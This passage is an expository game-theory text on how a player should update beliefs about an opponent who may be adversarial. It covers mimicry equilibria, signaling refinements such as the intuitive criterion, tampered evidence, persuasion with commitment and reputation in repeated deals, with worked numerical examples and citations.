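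Watching the small deal before deciding helps a player most when their prior is exactly at the threshold. With equal stakes of 1, it raises the average payoff by 0.4 at a prior of one half. If the loss is 9 instead, it raises the average payoff by 0.72 at a prior of 0.1 but adds nothing at a prior of one half, because the player would not trust the opponent after any outcome of the small deal.

### A host of unknown type

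The Monty Hall problem becomes a decision of this kind when the contestant is unsure of the host's rule. Enßlin and Westerkamp (2018), in *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem*, suppose that with probability h the host is hostile and opens another door only if the contestant has picked the prize. A host who isn't hostile follows the standard rule and always opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick.

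In 300 games, the contestant picks the prize about 100 times, and either kind of host then opens another door. In the other 200 games only a standard host does, which happens 200(1 − h) times. After an offer to switch, the chance that the contestant already holds the prize is therefore

100 / (100 + 200(1 − h)) = 1 / (3 − 2h).

This matches the earlier answers for a host of known type, and it equals 1/2 when h is 1/2. Switching is better than staying exactly when h is below 1/2.

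That cutoff applies to the probability the contestant held before the offer. A hostile host makes an offer only a third of the time, while a standard host always makes one, so an offer divides the odds of a hostile host by three. If h was 1/2, the offer lowers the probability that the host is hostile to 1/4. Enßlin and Westerkamp warn against comparing this 1/4 with one half and concluding that switching is safe.

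This follows from the threshold formula. Once there is an offer, switching against a standard host raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, a gain of 1/3. Switching against a hostile host lowers it from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. The decision threshold is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 1/4, which corresponds to a prior of 1/2 only because the offer is itself evidence about the host.

Enßlin and Westerkamp argue that a real host would keep h near one half, because that creates the most suspense for the audience. This is a guess about television, but one half is also the value at which switching and staying win equally often. Over all games, switching wins with probability 2(1 − h)/3 and staying wins with probability 1/3. Raising h from 0 to 1/2 therefore halves the chance of winning for a contestant who knows h and picks the better option. Raising it further lowers the chance only for contestants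 who switch regardless, because staying wins a third of the time against any host.

### What the player's ignorance is worth to the opponent

An opponent may also profit directly from the player's uncertainty. The standard example comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), their theory of repeated games with hidden information began in the early 1960s as reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

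Their example can be pictured as a thief who has a key to either the front or the back door of a warehouse. Both types of thief are adversarial, and p is the probability that the key fits the front door. Every night the thief tries one door and a guard watches one door. The thief gains 1 if the key fits and the guard is at the other door. The guard sees which door the thief tried but does not find out what is missing until the end.

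A thief who always tries the right door does well on the first night. From the second night on, the guard knows which key the thief has and watches that door, so the thief gets nothing. The thief can instead ignore the key and try the front door with probability 1 − p every night, where p is the probability that the key is for the front. If the guard watches the back, the thief succeeds by having the front key and trying the front door, which earns p(1 − p) on average. If the guard watches the front, the thief succeeds by having the back key and trying the back door, which earns the same average. The guard learns nothing about the key and cannot reduce the thief's average.

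Renault shows that no strategy earns the thief more than p(1 − p) a night in the long run. All of this comes from the guard's ignorance, since the thief would get nothing if the guard knew which key it was. The amount is 0.25 at a prior of one half and 0.09 at a prior of 0.1. The thief earns no more than one who never looked at the key, because any use of that knowledge would reveal it to the guard.

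*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) extends the analysis to types that can change. In its version of the game, one type can permanently become the other without the uninformed side seeing the change. The informed side still does best by concealing everything, and the amount it earns follows p(1 − p) as the belief p drifts.

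The peak at one half depends on the payoffs. If the signs are reversed, so that the informed side loses 1 wherever the thief would gain 1, concealment earns −p(1 − p), which is worst at one half. The informed side then does better to reveal its type at once and lose nothing. Renault gives another game in which, from a prior of one half, concealing everything and revealing everything both earn zero in the long run. But the informed side can earn 1 per round by choosing its first action so that the other side's belief moves to either 1/4 or 3/4, and then revealing nothing more.

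The general result covers all these cases. Suppose a curve shows what the informed side would earn per round at each possible belief if it concealed everything, and a string is stretched over the top of the curve. The height of the string at the prior is the most the informed side can earn per round in the long run, and it can earn that much with a single partial disclosure at the start. It cannot earn more because the limit on movement means the other side's belief must eventually settle. From a prior of one half, that belief can change by at most 0.05 per round on average over 100 rounds.

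An informed player may try to give its opponent the belief that makes the opponent's next choice hardest. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) compute an example in which a defender knows which of two sites is real and an attacker starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is the first. The defender begins by reinforcing the first site 71% of the time if it is real and 16% of the time if it is a decoy. An attacker who sees the first site reinforced raises its probability to 0.53, which makes the two sites equally attractive at the next important fork in the route. This belief is close to one half because the attacker loses about the same amount by going to the wrong site either way, 23 in one case and 26 in the other. Overall, hiding the real site improves the defender's result by 19%.

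Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, find a partial exception to the idea that a player just short of trusting is the easiest to manipulate. An agent who is either good or bad sees two test results each period and must show one of them to a decision-maker, who accepts the agent for that period if the agent is likely enough to be good. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, good agents pass a test 60% of the time, and bad ones pass 40% of the time. As with Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the averaging rule means the agent can win acceptance at most 60% of the time if the prior is 0.3, and at most 90% if it is 0.45.

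Bird and Frug prove that the agent can get as close as it likes to this maximum in the long run, unless the prior is so near the threshold that one flattering report would push it across. With these numbers, an agent who shows a pass whenever possible shows one 84% of the time if good and 64% if bad. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 1.31, so the exception covers priors between 0.43 and 0.5.

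To reach the maximum, the agent has to bring the decision-maker's belief exactly to the threshold, because confidence above it doesn't help the agent. This requires good agents with one pass and one fail to show the fail some of the time, which makes a pass weaker evidence. They will do that only if showing a pass has a disadvantage, which in Bird and Frug's equilibrium is a delay before the agent can be accepted. When the decision-maker is just below the threshold, a pass leads to immediate acceptance, so that delay can't occur.

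The protection is small. An agent can show passes until it is accepted and then switch to reports that reveal nothing, which is possible at these pass rates. Starting from a prior of 0.45, this strategy wins acceptance in the long run at least 79% of the time. The maximum is 90%, and 45% of agents deserve acceptance.

### One half as a statement of ignorance

Players also start from one half because they have no idea what else to use. They reason that a partner is either honest or adversarial, and that without grounds to favour either possibility, they should give both the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, and the probability it gives depends on how the player lists the possibilities. If the list is honest, patient adversary and hasty adversary, the probability of an adversary is 2/3. If the player instead divides honest partners into those who are honest on principle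 and those who want repeat business, it is 1/3.

The choice of list can affect the decision. Suppose two players agree that honest partners and patient adversaries always deliver and that hasty adversaries always cheat. Both see a delivery, and the stakes are equal. The first player started with a probability of 1/3 for each type, so she now considers an honest partner and a patient adversary equally likely and is indifferent about trusting. The second started with 1/2 for honest partners and 1/4 for each kind of adversary, so he now puts the probability of an adversary at 1/3 and trusts.

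With equal stakes, a prior of one half also puts the player exactly at the decision threshold, so the slightest apparent evidence of honesty is enough to win trust. If half of all partners are honest, this does little harm, since trusting everyone breaks even. But if the player chose one half only out of ignorance and 80% of partners are adversarial, a player who trusts everyone because of a signal that any partner can produce will lose an average of 0.6 of the stake per deal.

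Where a base rate exists, meaning the proportion of adversaries among similar opponents, it is a better prior than one half. Even a rough base rate can change the result a great deal. Suppose an investigator in 1942 started from Ringle's estimate that 3% of people of Japanese descent were potential saboteurs or agents. The investigator then learned a fact about one person that was 20 times as likely to be true of a potential saboteur or agent as of anyone else. The probability that this person was one would rise from 0.03 to 0.38. An investigator who started from one half, on the grounds that a person is either loyal or not, would reach 0.95 from the same fact.

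The base rate has to describe the opponents the player meets. If 5% of firms are adversarial but adversarial firms approach strangers ten times as often as honest ones, about 34% of the firms that approach a stranger are adversarial. A player who picks a firm at random from a directory can use 5% as the base rate.

If nobody has counted how many partners are adversarial, the player can still work out which priors would change the decision. With a mimicry rate of 20% and equal stakes, a delivery justifies trust for any prior below 0.83, so starting from 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 leads to the same decision. If the loss is nine times the gain, the cutoff is 0.36, and a player who started from 1/3 should trust while one who started from 1/2 should refuse. The decision then depends on how the player happened to list the types, so it would be worth getting a real estimate of how many partners are adversarial.

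## Updating on one action when the opponent anticipates the update

A player who knows how many partners are adversarial still needs a mimicry rate, which adversaries choose in anticipation of the player's response. The player can look for it by guessing a rate, computing the posterior after a delivery, and finding their own best reply. The adversary's best reply to that becomes the next guess, and the player repeats the process until the guess stops changing.

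With a prior of 0.4, the procedure settles quickly. Suppose the first guess at the mimicry rate is 20%. A delivery then lowers the probability of an adversary to 0.12, so the player trusts, and every adversary who expects this delivers. The mimicry rate is now 100%, so a delivery leaves the probability at 0.4, still below the decision threshold of one half. The player keeps trusting and the adversaries keep delivering. This is an equilibrium because each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, and the player's beliefs follow from the adversaries' strategy by Bayes' rule.

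With a prior of 0.6, the procedure never settles.

| Guessed mimicry rate | Posterior after a delivery | Player's best reply | Adversary's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | trust | always deliver |
| 100% | 0.6 | refuse | always cheat |
| 0% | 0 | trust | always deliver |

The next guess is 100% again, and the replies go round in a circle. An equilibrium still exists, but both sides have to vary what they do. The player will vary only if trusting and refusing pay the same, which requires a posterior of exactly one half. That happens when a delivery is as likely to come from an adversary as from an honest partner, so pm = 1 − p, or

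m = (1 − p)/p.

At a prior of 0.6, the mimicry rate is therefore 2/3. Among 100 partners, 40 of the 60 adversaries deliver, as do all 40 honest partners. Adversaries will mix delivering and cheating only if both are worth the same to them. Cheating is worth 0.25 and winning the player's trust is worth 1, so the player must trust a quarter of the partners who deliver. No other combination of rates is stable. If the player trusted more often, every adversary would deliver, and the player should then refuse. If the player trusted less often, every adversary would cheat, and the player should then trust anyone who delivers.

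At a posterior of one half, any rate of trust would give the player the same expected payoff. The player trusts exactly a quarter of the time because only that rate gives adversaries no reason to change what they do. The player doesn't have to randomize deliberately. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, points out that officials may differ in how perceptive they are and impostors in how much suspicion they arouse, so the response looks random to anyone planning to deceive.

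### What the player gains from watching

| Prior | Mimicry rate | A delivery divides the odds of an adversary by | Posterior after a delivery | Chance of trust after a delivery | Player's average payoff | Adversary's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
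| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Game theorists call the outcome in the top row pooling, because both types act alike and their actions don't distinguish them. The outcomes in the other rows are mixed, or semi-separating. Cheating proves that the partner is an adversary, while delivering only makes that less likely. When the prior probability of an adversary is just above one half, a delivery is very weak evidence, because nearly all adversaries deliver. At a prior of 0.9, it is strong evidence, because the player is so suspicious that only one adversary in nine delivers.

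Here even strong evidence adds nothing to the player's earnings. When the prior p is below one half, the player trusts everyone and earns 1 − 2p, the same as without the small deal. When p is above one half, the player earns zero, the same as by refusing everyone unseen. If adversaries really delivered only 20% of the time, watching the small deal would be worth 0.28 per encounter at a prior of 0.6. A naive updater who assumes that rate instead loses 0.2 at that prior, and as much as 0.67 at higher priors.

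Honest partners do worse than the player. At a prior of 0.49 they always get the large deal, and at 0.51 the player turns away three quarters of them.

The damage can be greater when a misunderstanding leads to a fight. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2017) analyzes a crisis in which a weak defender does not know whether a challenger is tough or weak. If the defender resists, a tough challenger attacks and a weak one backs down. If she knew the challenger's type, there would be no war, because she would give way to a tough challenger and a weak one would never escalate. With Slantchev's payoffs, she prefers to resist if the probability that the challenger is tough is below 0.8. Suppose she initially puts that probability at 0.5. All tough challengers and a quarter of weak ones then escalate, so seeing an escalation raises her estimate to exactly 0.8. At that point she is indifferent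 and resists half the time, so a quarter of all encounters end in war. If her initial estimate is 0.9, both types escalate and she always gives way, so there is no war.

### Whose stakes set the mimicry rate

The adversary's payoffs do not appear in the formula (1 − p)/p, because the mimicry rate has to make the player indifferent. If trusting an honest partner gains G and trusting an adversary loses C, the equilibrium rate becomes

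m = (1 − p)/p × G/C,

provided that this is below 1. Doubling the player's loss to 2 halves the mimicry rate, from 2/3 to 1/3 at a prior of 0.6, and the player still trusts a quarter of deliveries. If the adversary's prize doubles instead, the mimicry rate stays at 2/3 but the player trusts only one delivery in eight.

Fearon finds the same pattern in a game where some members of one group pretend to belong to another, and officials can pay to investigate anyone who claims membership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigation costs 1, an undetected impostor costs the officials 20, and investigators catch half of the impostors they examine. Investigating is worthwhile if more than 10% of claimants are impostors, because at 10% the expected saving (0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1) equals the cost. The share settles at 10%, however much the impostors want to pass, because officials would investigate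 everyone and deter impostors if it were higher, and would stop investigating and attract more if it were lower. If an undetected impostor cost 40, the share would settle at 5%.

Harsher punishment does not reduce the number of impostors in this range. It makes posing less tempting, so officials investigate less often and each impostor is more likely to get through. Fearon suggests that the officials' stakes may explain why few people seem to try to pass as members of another group during a genocide. The killers care so much about catching impostors that they would check nearly everyone if attempts were at all common.

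These results hold only while officials investigate some claimants and not others. If potential impostors are few or harmless, officials investigate nobody, and a larger prize attracts more impostors. A larger prize also attracts more impostors when investigations are unreliable and the prize is large enough that people will try to pass even if they are sure to be investigated. Fearon therefore doubts that data from real cases would show any simple relation between the stakes and the amount of mimicry.

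### What makes an action informative

The player learns so little from the small deal because an adversary who mimics an honest partner gives up only 0.25 to win 1. If cheating on the small deal gained 1.5 instead, adversaries would cheat even if a delivery guaranteed the player's trust. Every delivery would then come from an honest partner. This separating outcome earns the player 0.4 per encounter at a prior of 0.6. For an action to prove honesty, an adversary must lose more by mimicking it than it gains from being believed.

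The action can still help if only some adversaries meet that condition. Suppose half of the 60 adversaries would gain 1.5 by cheating on the small deal and the other half 0.25. At most 30 adversaries deliver, alongside 40 honest partners, so the probability that a partner who delivers is adversarial is at most 0.43, and the player trusts them. The player earns 0.1 per encounter, compared with nothing from refusing everyone.

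However, if the small deal offers a cheat 1.5, the player might lose as much on it as on the large deal it was meant to protect. A better test costs an adversary a lot and an honest partner little. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, use the example of a used-car warranty, which is more expensive to honour if the car is bad. In the partner example, the player could ask for a deposit that the partner forfeits by cheating on the large deal and otherwise gets back. With a deposit above 0.75, an adversary who won the player's trust would keep less than the 0.25 available from cheating at once. This works only if someone reliable holds the deposit.

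At the other extreme, some opponents can mislead the player without giving anything up. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, the host wants the contestant to lose and can open any door, or none, without penalty. The contestant can win a third of the time by always keeping the door they chose first, and the host can hold them to a third by never opening a door. An opened door therefore can't help a contestant who understands the situation, since the host would have left it shut if acting on it improved the contestant's chances.

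Table talk in poker is similar. If claiming a strong hand made opponents fold, players with weak hands would claim one just as often, and the claim would soon mean nothing. Talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide, as Kreps and Sobel explain, but poker players are competing for the same money.

A bet is different because a bluffer loses money when the other player calls. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and the opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can bet $100. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, which makes calling break even because a call wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 otherwise. The bet raises the probability of an unbeatable hand from 0.5 to 0.67. The other player calls half the time, so a bluff also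 breaks even.

A larger bet is not necessarily more convincing. If the opponent could bet $300 into the same pot, bluffs would make up 43% of the bets, because the other player would get worse odds on a call and would need more bluffs to make calling worthwhile. How much a bet reveals depends on how its cost compares for the two types and on what each hopes to gain, so the size of the cost alone is weak evidence.

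### Evidence that someone has tampered with

*Circular belief updating*, an online discussion, gives a simple argument that ignoring evidence an adversary could have influenced is never better, on average, than using it properly. In the argument, a player receives evidence that an opponent may have altered, then states a probability. The player is scored by a proper scoring rule, under which people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold.

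Suppose the player knows the tamperer's strategy, though not what the tamperer did in this case.

1. Whatever evidence arrives, the player can use that strategy to compute the correct posterior. Under a proper scoring rule, stating it scores at least as well on average, given that evidence, as stating the prior.
2. This is true of every piece of evidence that could arrive, so it is also true of the average over all of them.
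3. Stating the prior every time earns the same average score whatever the tamperer does, because tampering with the evidence does not change how many opponents are adversarial.

In every equilibrium, the player's strategy is a best reply to the tamperer's, so the player scores at least as well on average as someone who keeps the prior.

One common proper scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for an adversary and 0 for an honest partner, so lower scores are better. At a prior of 0.6, someone who always states 0.6 scores 0.24 on average. In the equilibrium of the partner example, the player states 0.5 after the 80% of encounters that begin with a delivery and 1 after the rest, and averages 0.20. The naive updater states 0.23 every time and averages 0.38. Updating correctly therefore makes the player's beliefs more accurate than the prior even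 when the opponent anticipates the update, but it doesn't raise the player's payoff in the partner example, because at 0.5 the player gains nothing by trusting.

The result concerns averages, so the tamperer can still mislead the player in individual cases. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) calls a message deceptive if another available message would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. At a prior of 0.6, an adversary who delivers lowers the player's probability that the opponent is adversarial to 0.5, whereas cheating would have raised it to 1. Delivering is therefore deceptive by Sobel's definition, even though the player has made no mistake. Such deception cannot happen in a separating equilibrium, where every action reveals the truth, or to a player whose beliefs do not respond to the message.

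One participant in the discussion objected that a player who doesn't know there is a tamperer has no such protection and will lose. The reply was to treat the tamperer's presence as one more thing the player is uncertain about. The proof still works if the player includes the probability of a tamperer in the calculation.

In the partner example, suppose half of the 60 adversaries anticipate the player's update and all deliver, while the other half still deliver 20% of the time. Then 36 adversaries and 40 honest partners deliver. The probability that a partner who delivers is an adversary is 0.47, so the player should trust, and earns 0.04 per encounter. The small deal has some value until about 58% of adversaries anticipate the update, and beyond that the player earns zero again. The reply to the objection is sound for a player who gives the tamperer roughly the right probability. The proof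 does not apply to a player who gives the tamperer no probability, because that player updates naively and assumes the wrong strategy for the opponent.

Distrusting everything is a Bayesian player's best policy only when the tamperer can freely alter anything. Suppose adversaries always cheat but can disguise a cheat as a delivery one time in ten. An apparent delivery would then lower the probability of an adversary from 0.6 to 0.13, and a player who refused to update would pass up a good deal.

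### An opponent who can commit

So far, adversaries have decided whether to deliver only on reaching the small deal. Some opponents can bind themselves earlier, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does by choosing an investigation. For example, an agency that supplies all the player's partners might be able to publicly bind its adversarial ones to a mimicry rate. At a prior of 0.6, it would choose a rate of 2/3 or slightly less. The player's posterior after a delivery would then be one half or slightly less, so the player could trust everyone who delivers.

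The adversaries mimic at the same rate as they did without commitment, and a delivery is the same evidence about whether a partner is an adversary. But the player now trusts every delivery instead of one in four, and so trusts 80% of partners instead of 20%. An adversary's average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.75, while the player still earns zero.

The general limit follows from counting. All honest partners deliver, and they make up 1 − p of the total. If q is the decision threshold, adversaries can make up at most a share q of the partners the player trusts, so honest partners must make up at least 1 − q. The trusted group can therefore be no larger than

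(1 − p)/(1 − q).

At a threshold of one half, this is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If the player's loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.1 and the limit falls to 44%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, such schemes leave the player certain of being right when making the decision the opponent likes least, and indifferent between two decisions when uncertain. The agency therefore never has an honest partner cheat, and it makes a delivery only as convincing as necessary.

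Without the agency, an adversary can't get this result by promising to cheat a third of the time, because making the promise would identify the partner as an adversary. The player would also have no reason to believe the promise, since an adversary who has reached the small deal does better by delivering once the player trusts every delivery.

Commitment does not have to be perfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a central bank that sometimes issues the official report it is committed to and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader wants, while the firm reading the report cannot tell which it is. Suppose the agency controls only half of its adversaries, and the rest all deliver. The agency can compensate by binding the half it controls to a mimicry rate of 1/3, which brings the overall rate back to 2/3. If it controlled less than a third of them, more than two thirds would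 deliver even if all those under control cheated, and the player could no longer trust every delivery.

### Actions that nobody expected

Bayes' rule can't be applied to an action that no type takes in equilibrium, because it would require dividing zero by zero. At a prior of 0.4 nobody cheats in equilibrium, but a player who saw a cheat would still know the partner wasn't honest, since honest partners never cheat by definition. Usually the right inference is less clear. Beliefs about unexpected actions can still matter a great deal, because they determine whether anyone would take one.

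*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) gives the standard example. A man is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1. He orders beer or quiche for breakfast, and a bully who sees the order decides whether to challenge him to a duel. The bully wants to duel a wimp but not a surly man, and is indifferent when the two are equally likely. A surly man prefers beer and a wimp prefers quiche. Either type gets a payoff of 1 for his preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a duel.

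In one equilibrium, both types order beer. The bully learns nothing from the order, so his belief that the man is not a wimp stays at 0.9 and he leaves him alone. He would fight anyone who ordered quiche, so the wimp orders beer even though he prefers quiche. If 60% of such men were wimps, this equilibrium would break down in the same way as pooling does in the partner example. The solution would also have the same form, with two thirds of the wimps ordering beer and the bully fighting half of the men who ordered it.

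A stranger equilibrium also exists at the original prior, in which both types order quiche. The surly man avoids beer because the bully would take a beer drinker for a wimp and fight him. Nobody orders beer in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't rule out the bully's belief. Slantchev describes this kind of equilibrium as "threatening with beliefs", as do Kreps and Sobel. In Slantchev's crisis, the defender could deter every challenger in the same way, by treating any escalation as a sign of weakness.

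Cho and Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs, called the intuitive criterion. Under this test, the observer rules out any type that could not do better with the unexpected action than in the equilibrium, even if the observer responded as favourably as he reasonably could. A wimp who eats quiche in peace gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while a surly man gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. The bully should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave him alone. The surly man then orders beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails the test. The equilibrium in which both order beer passes, because only a wimp could gain by switching to quiche, and the bully is right to fight anyone who does.

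The criterion can rule out a common form of suspicion. Suppose that at a prior of 0.6 no partner ever asks for an audit, and the player would treat a request for one as a trick. An honest partner gains 1 from the large deal, and an audit lowers an honest partner's payoff by 0.1 and an adversary's by 0.9. Without an audit, both types get 0.25 on average. If an audit guaranteed trust, an honest partner would get 0.9 and an adversary 0.1, so only an honest partner could gain by asking for one. The player's suspicion is therefore unreasonable, and a player who drops it can use audits to tell the types apart.

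If the audit lowers an adversary's payoff by 0.7, the criterion no longer rules out an adversary, who could still get 0.3. *Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a stricter test, due to Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, that rules out a type if every response that would tempt it would tempt another type more. An adversary would ask for this audit only if it led to trust at least 95% of the time, while an honest partner would ask if it led to trust more than 35% of the time. Under the stricter test, the player should therefore attribute the request to an honest partner. But if the player trusted every audited partner, adversaries would start asking for audits too. The test shows that blanket suspicion of audits is unreasonable, but it doesn't show that an audit proves honesty.

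Both tests have critics. According to Wolitzky, the intuitive criterion relies on an implicit speech in which the person taking the unexpected action explains who could gain from it. Joseph Stiglitz objected that if people can make such speeches, the game should include them. Kreps and Sobel report another complaint, that the criterion measures each type's gain against its equilibrium payoff even when it is used to argue that the equilibrium will collapse. The criterion also rules nothing out when messages don't directly affect payoffs, so it can't make table talk credible.

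Kreps and Sobel find one implication of the criterion especially hard to accept. Suppose 1% of used cars are bad, and every seller offers the same terms. An owner of a good car can always offer a slightly longer warranty at a price that the owner of a bad car would not want to match. Under the criterion, buyers should conclude that this car is good, so sellers stop offering the same terms. Warranties on good cars get longer until no owner of a bad car would want to match them, and that length is the same whether bad cars are 1% of the market or 50%. Yet if there were no bad cars, nobody would need a warranty. It seems more likely that sellers would keep offering the same terms when bad cars are so rare, and Kreps and Sobel cite an alternative test that allows this.

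One newer approach, which Wolitzky credits to Tommaso Denti, avoids the imaginary speeches by making the bully pay a small cost to find out what the man ordered. Nobody orders beer in the quiche equilibrium, so the bully would save money by not watching. A surly man could then order beer safely, so the equilibrium disappears. As the cost of watching shrinks towards zero, the wimps order beer almost every time, which is the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects. It is reassuring that two different arguments lead to the same outcome here, although Wolitzky notes that they do not in every game.

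Solving larger games takes a computer program, which also needs a rule for beliefs about unexpected actions. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an algorithm for two-player games that repeatedly adjusts each side's strategy to reduce its regret at every decision, given its beliefs at that point. The beliefs and strategies must fit a single ranking of all possible courses of play by plausibility, including those the strategies never reach. They prove that the algorithm converges to a solution in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it also performed well in their experiments on other games. The ranking requirement is weaker than the intuitive criterion. It allows the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche, because the bully can still rank a beer-drinking wimp as more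 plausible than a beer-drinking surly man.

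## Updating on a record of good behaviour

If adversaries deliver 20% of the time on every deal, whatever they did before, each delivery divides the odds that the opponent is an adversary by five, and three in a row divide them by 125. But an adversary who is waiting for a bigger prize will deliver every time until the prize arrives, and a record of such deliveries leaves the odds unchanged. To interpret a record, the player has to work out when an adversary would find it worthwhile to wait.

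### An enemy who waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a receiver of information who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can show reliability. According to *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated persuasion, the two meet a fixed number of times. The sender is either a friend who wants what the receiver wants or an enemy who wants the opposite. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to pass as a friend, and Sobel's theory covers when the enemy does best to "cash in" on the resulting reputation.

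A longer version of the partner example shows how the player's belief changes. Suppose the two sides can do four deals in turn, with stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the player trusts the partner with a deal, the player gains the stake when the partner delivers and loses it when the partner cheats. An adversary gains the stake by cheating and nothing by delivering. Honest partners always deliver, so one cheat ends the player's trust for good. The prior probability of an adversary is 0.8. In equilibrium, a partner who keeps delivering produces this path:

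| Stake | Probability of an adversary before the deal | Chance that the player trusts | Chance that an adversary delivers if trusted | Probability of an adversary after a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The table is easiest to work out from the bottom. An adversary gains nothing by waiting after the last deal, so it will cheat then, and the player trusts only if the probability of an adversary is at most one half. Before the third deal, that probability is 0.75. If every adversary delivered on the third deal, the probability would stay at 0.75 and the player would refuse the last deal, so delivering would gain the adversary nothing. If every adversary cheated on the third deal, a delivery would prove honesty, so an adversary could earn 8 by delivering and then cheating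 on the last deal, instead of 4 by cheating on the third. In the only stable outcome, a third of adversaries deliver, so a delivery lowers the probability to exactly one half. The player then trusts half the time, which makes a certain 4 and an even chance of 8 equally attractive to an adversary.

The same reasoning gives the second row. In the first deal, an adversary who delivers gives up 1 to keep a position worth 2, so all adversaries deliver and the player learns nothing.

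After three deliveries, the player still puts the probability that the partner is an adversary at 0.5. A naive player who assumed that adversaries mimic honest partners 20% of the time on every deal would put it at 0.03, just as the stake reached 8. Most of the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 comes from the third deal, when many adversaries would rather take the money than deliver. The number of deliveries in a record therefore matters less than how many of them an adversary would have been tempted to skip.

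The player earns 2.2 on average over the four deals, compared with nothing from refusing them all. All of this comes from the first two deals, when most adversaries are still behaving well. Sobel offers his theory partly as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The example shows that these can work even when the record is weak evidence, because an adversary who is waiting provides good service in the meantime.

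This also affects the order in which the player should take risks. Suppose the prior probability that the opponent is adversarial is only 0.4. With stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, every adversary waits for the last deal to cheat, so the player learns nothing from the first three deliveries. The player gains 7 from them and an average of 1.6 from the last deal, or 8.6 in total. With the order reversed, every adversary cheats on the first deal, because no later one is worth as much. The first delivery then proves that the opponent is honest, but the player's average total falls to 5.8. Starting small is better for the player here, even though starting large would reveal more. However, the early deliveries give the player no reason to feel safer about the deal worth 8.

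As in a single encounter, a larger prize for the adversary makes the player trust less often but does not change the beliefs in the table. If the last deal were worth 80, the player would trust the opponent on that deal only one time in 20.

The example fixes the stakes in advance, but one side often chooses them. Atakan and colleagues (2020) describe an investor who sets the stakes by deciding how much to save before taking a financial adviser's recommendation, and note that the adviser might instead set them by controlling which investments are available. If the partner can set the stakes, the player should also interpret a sudden offer of a much larger deal. An honest partner might make the offer because business is going well, while an adversary might make it because the player's trust is now worth exploiting.

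Lenders face the same problem when they read credit histories. In *Collateral and Reputation* (2025), a borrower who is able to default may repay now, as an honest borrower would, to gain from defaulting on a later loan. Each lender tries to infer the borrower's type from the borrower's history and the terms of the proposed loan.

An adversary can also build a record by leaving an opportunity unused. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) analyse a spy who is known to be hostile but may or may not have a secret source of information. A spy who has one leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target begins to act more openly. A single decision to wait could explain every day on which the spy does nothing, as it could in the quiet winter of 1942.

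### An opponent who wants to be feared

A threatening opponent may imitate a fearsome type instead of a harmless one. The standard example is the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A company with a local monopoly faces a different possible competitor each round. If the competitor stays out, it gets nothing and the company gains v. If it enters, the company can give in, which earns the competitor k and the company nothing. The company can also fight, for example with a price war, which costs the competitor c and the company x.

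Fighting the last competitor would cost the company money and deter nobody, so the company gives in. The second-last competitor can foresee that a fight would not deter the last, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, which implies that every competitor enters and the company never fights. Selten himself found it implausible that competitors would keep entering after watching several fights.

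In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the problem by adding a small probability that the company is "tough" and always fights. A normal company has the payoffs above. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, set out the model and extend it. Let r be the company's reputation, meaning the probability that it is tough, and let f be the probability that a normal company fights. After a fight, Bayes' rule gives

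new reputation = r / (r + (1 − r)f).

A company that gives in is certainly normal, and every later competitor enters.

A competitor that enters the market gains k if the company doesn't fight and loses c if it does, so it breaks even when the probability of a fight is b = k/(k + c). It stays out if a fight is more likely than that. The last competitor knows that only a tough company would fight, so it stays out if r, the probability that the company is tough, is above b.

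Suppose that two competitors are left and r is below b. A normal company that always fought would leave its reputation at r, so the last competitor would enter and the fight would be wasted. If it never fought, a single fight would convince the last competitor that it was tough. It therefore fights just often enough to raise its reputation to b, where the last competitor is indifferent. Setting the new reputation equal to b gives the mixing rule

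f = r(1 − b) / (b(1 − r)).

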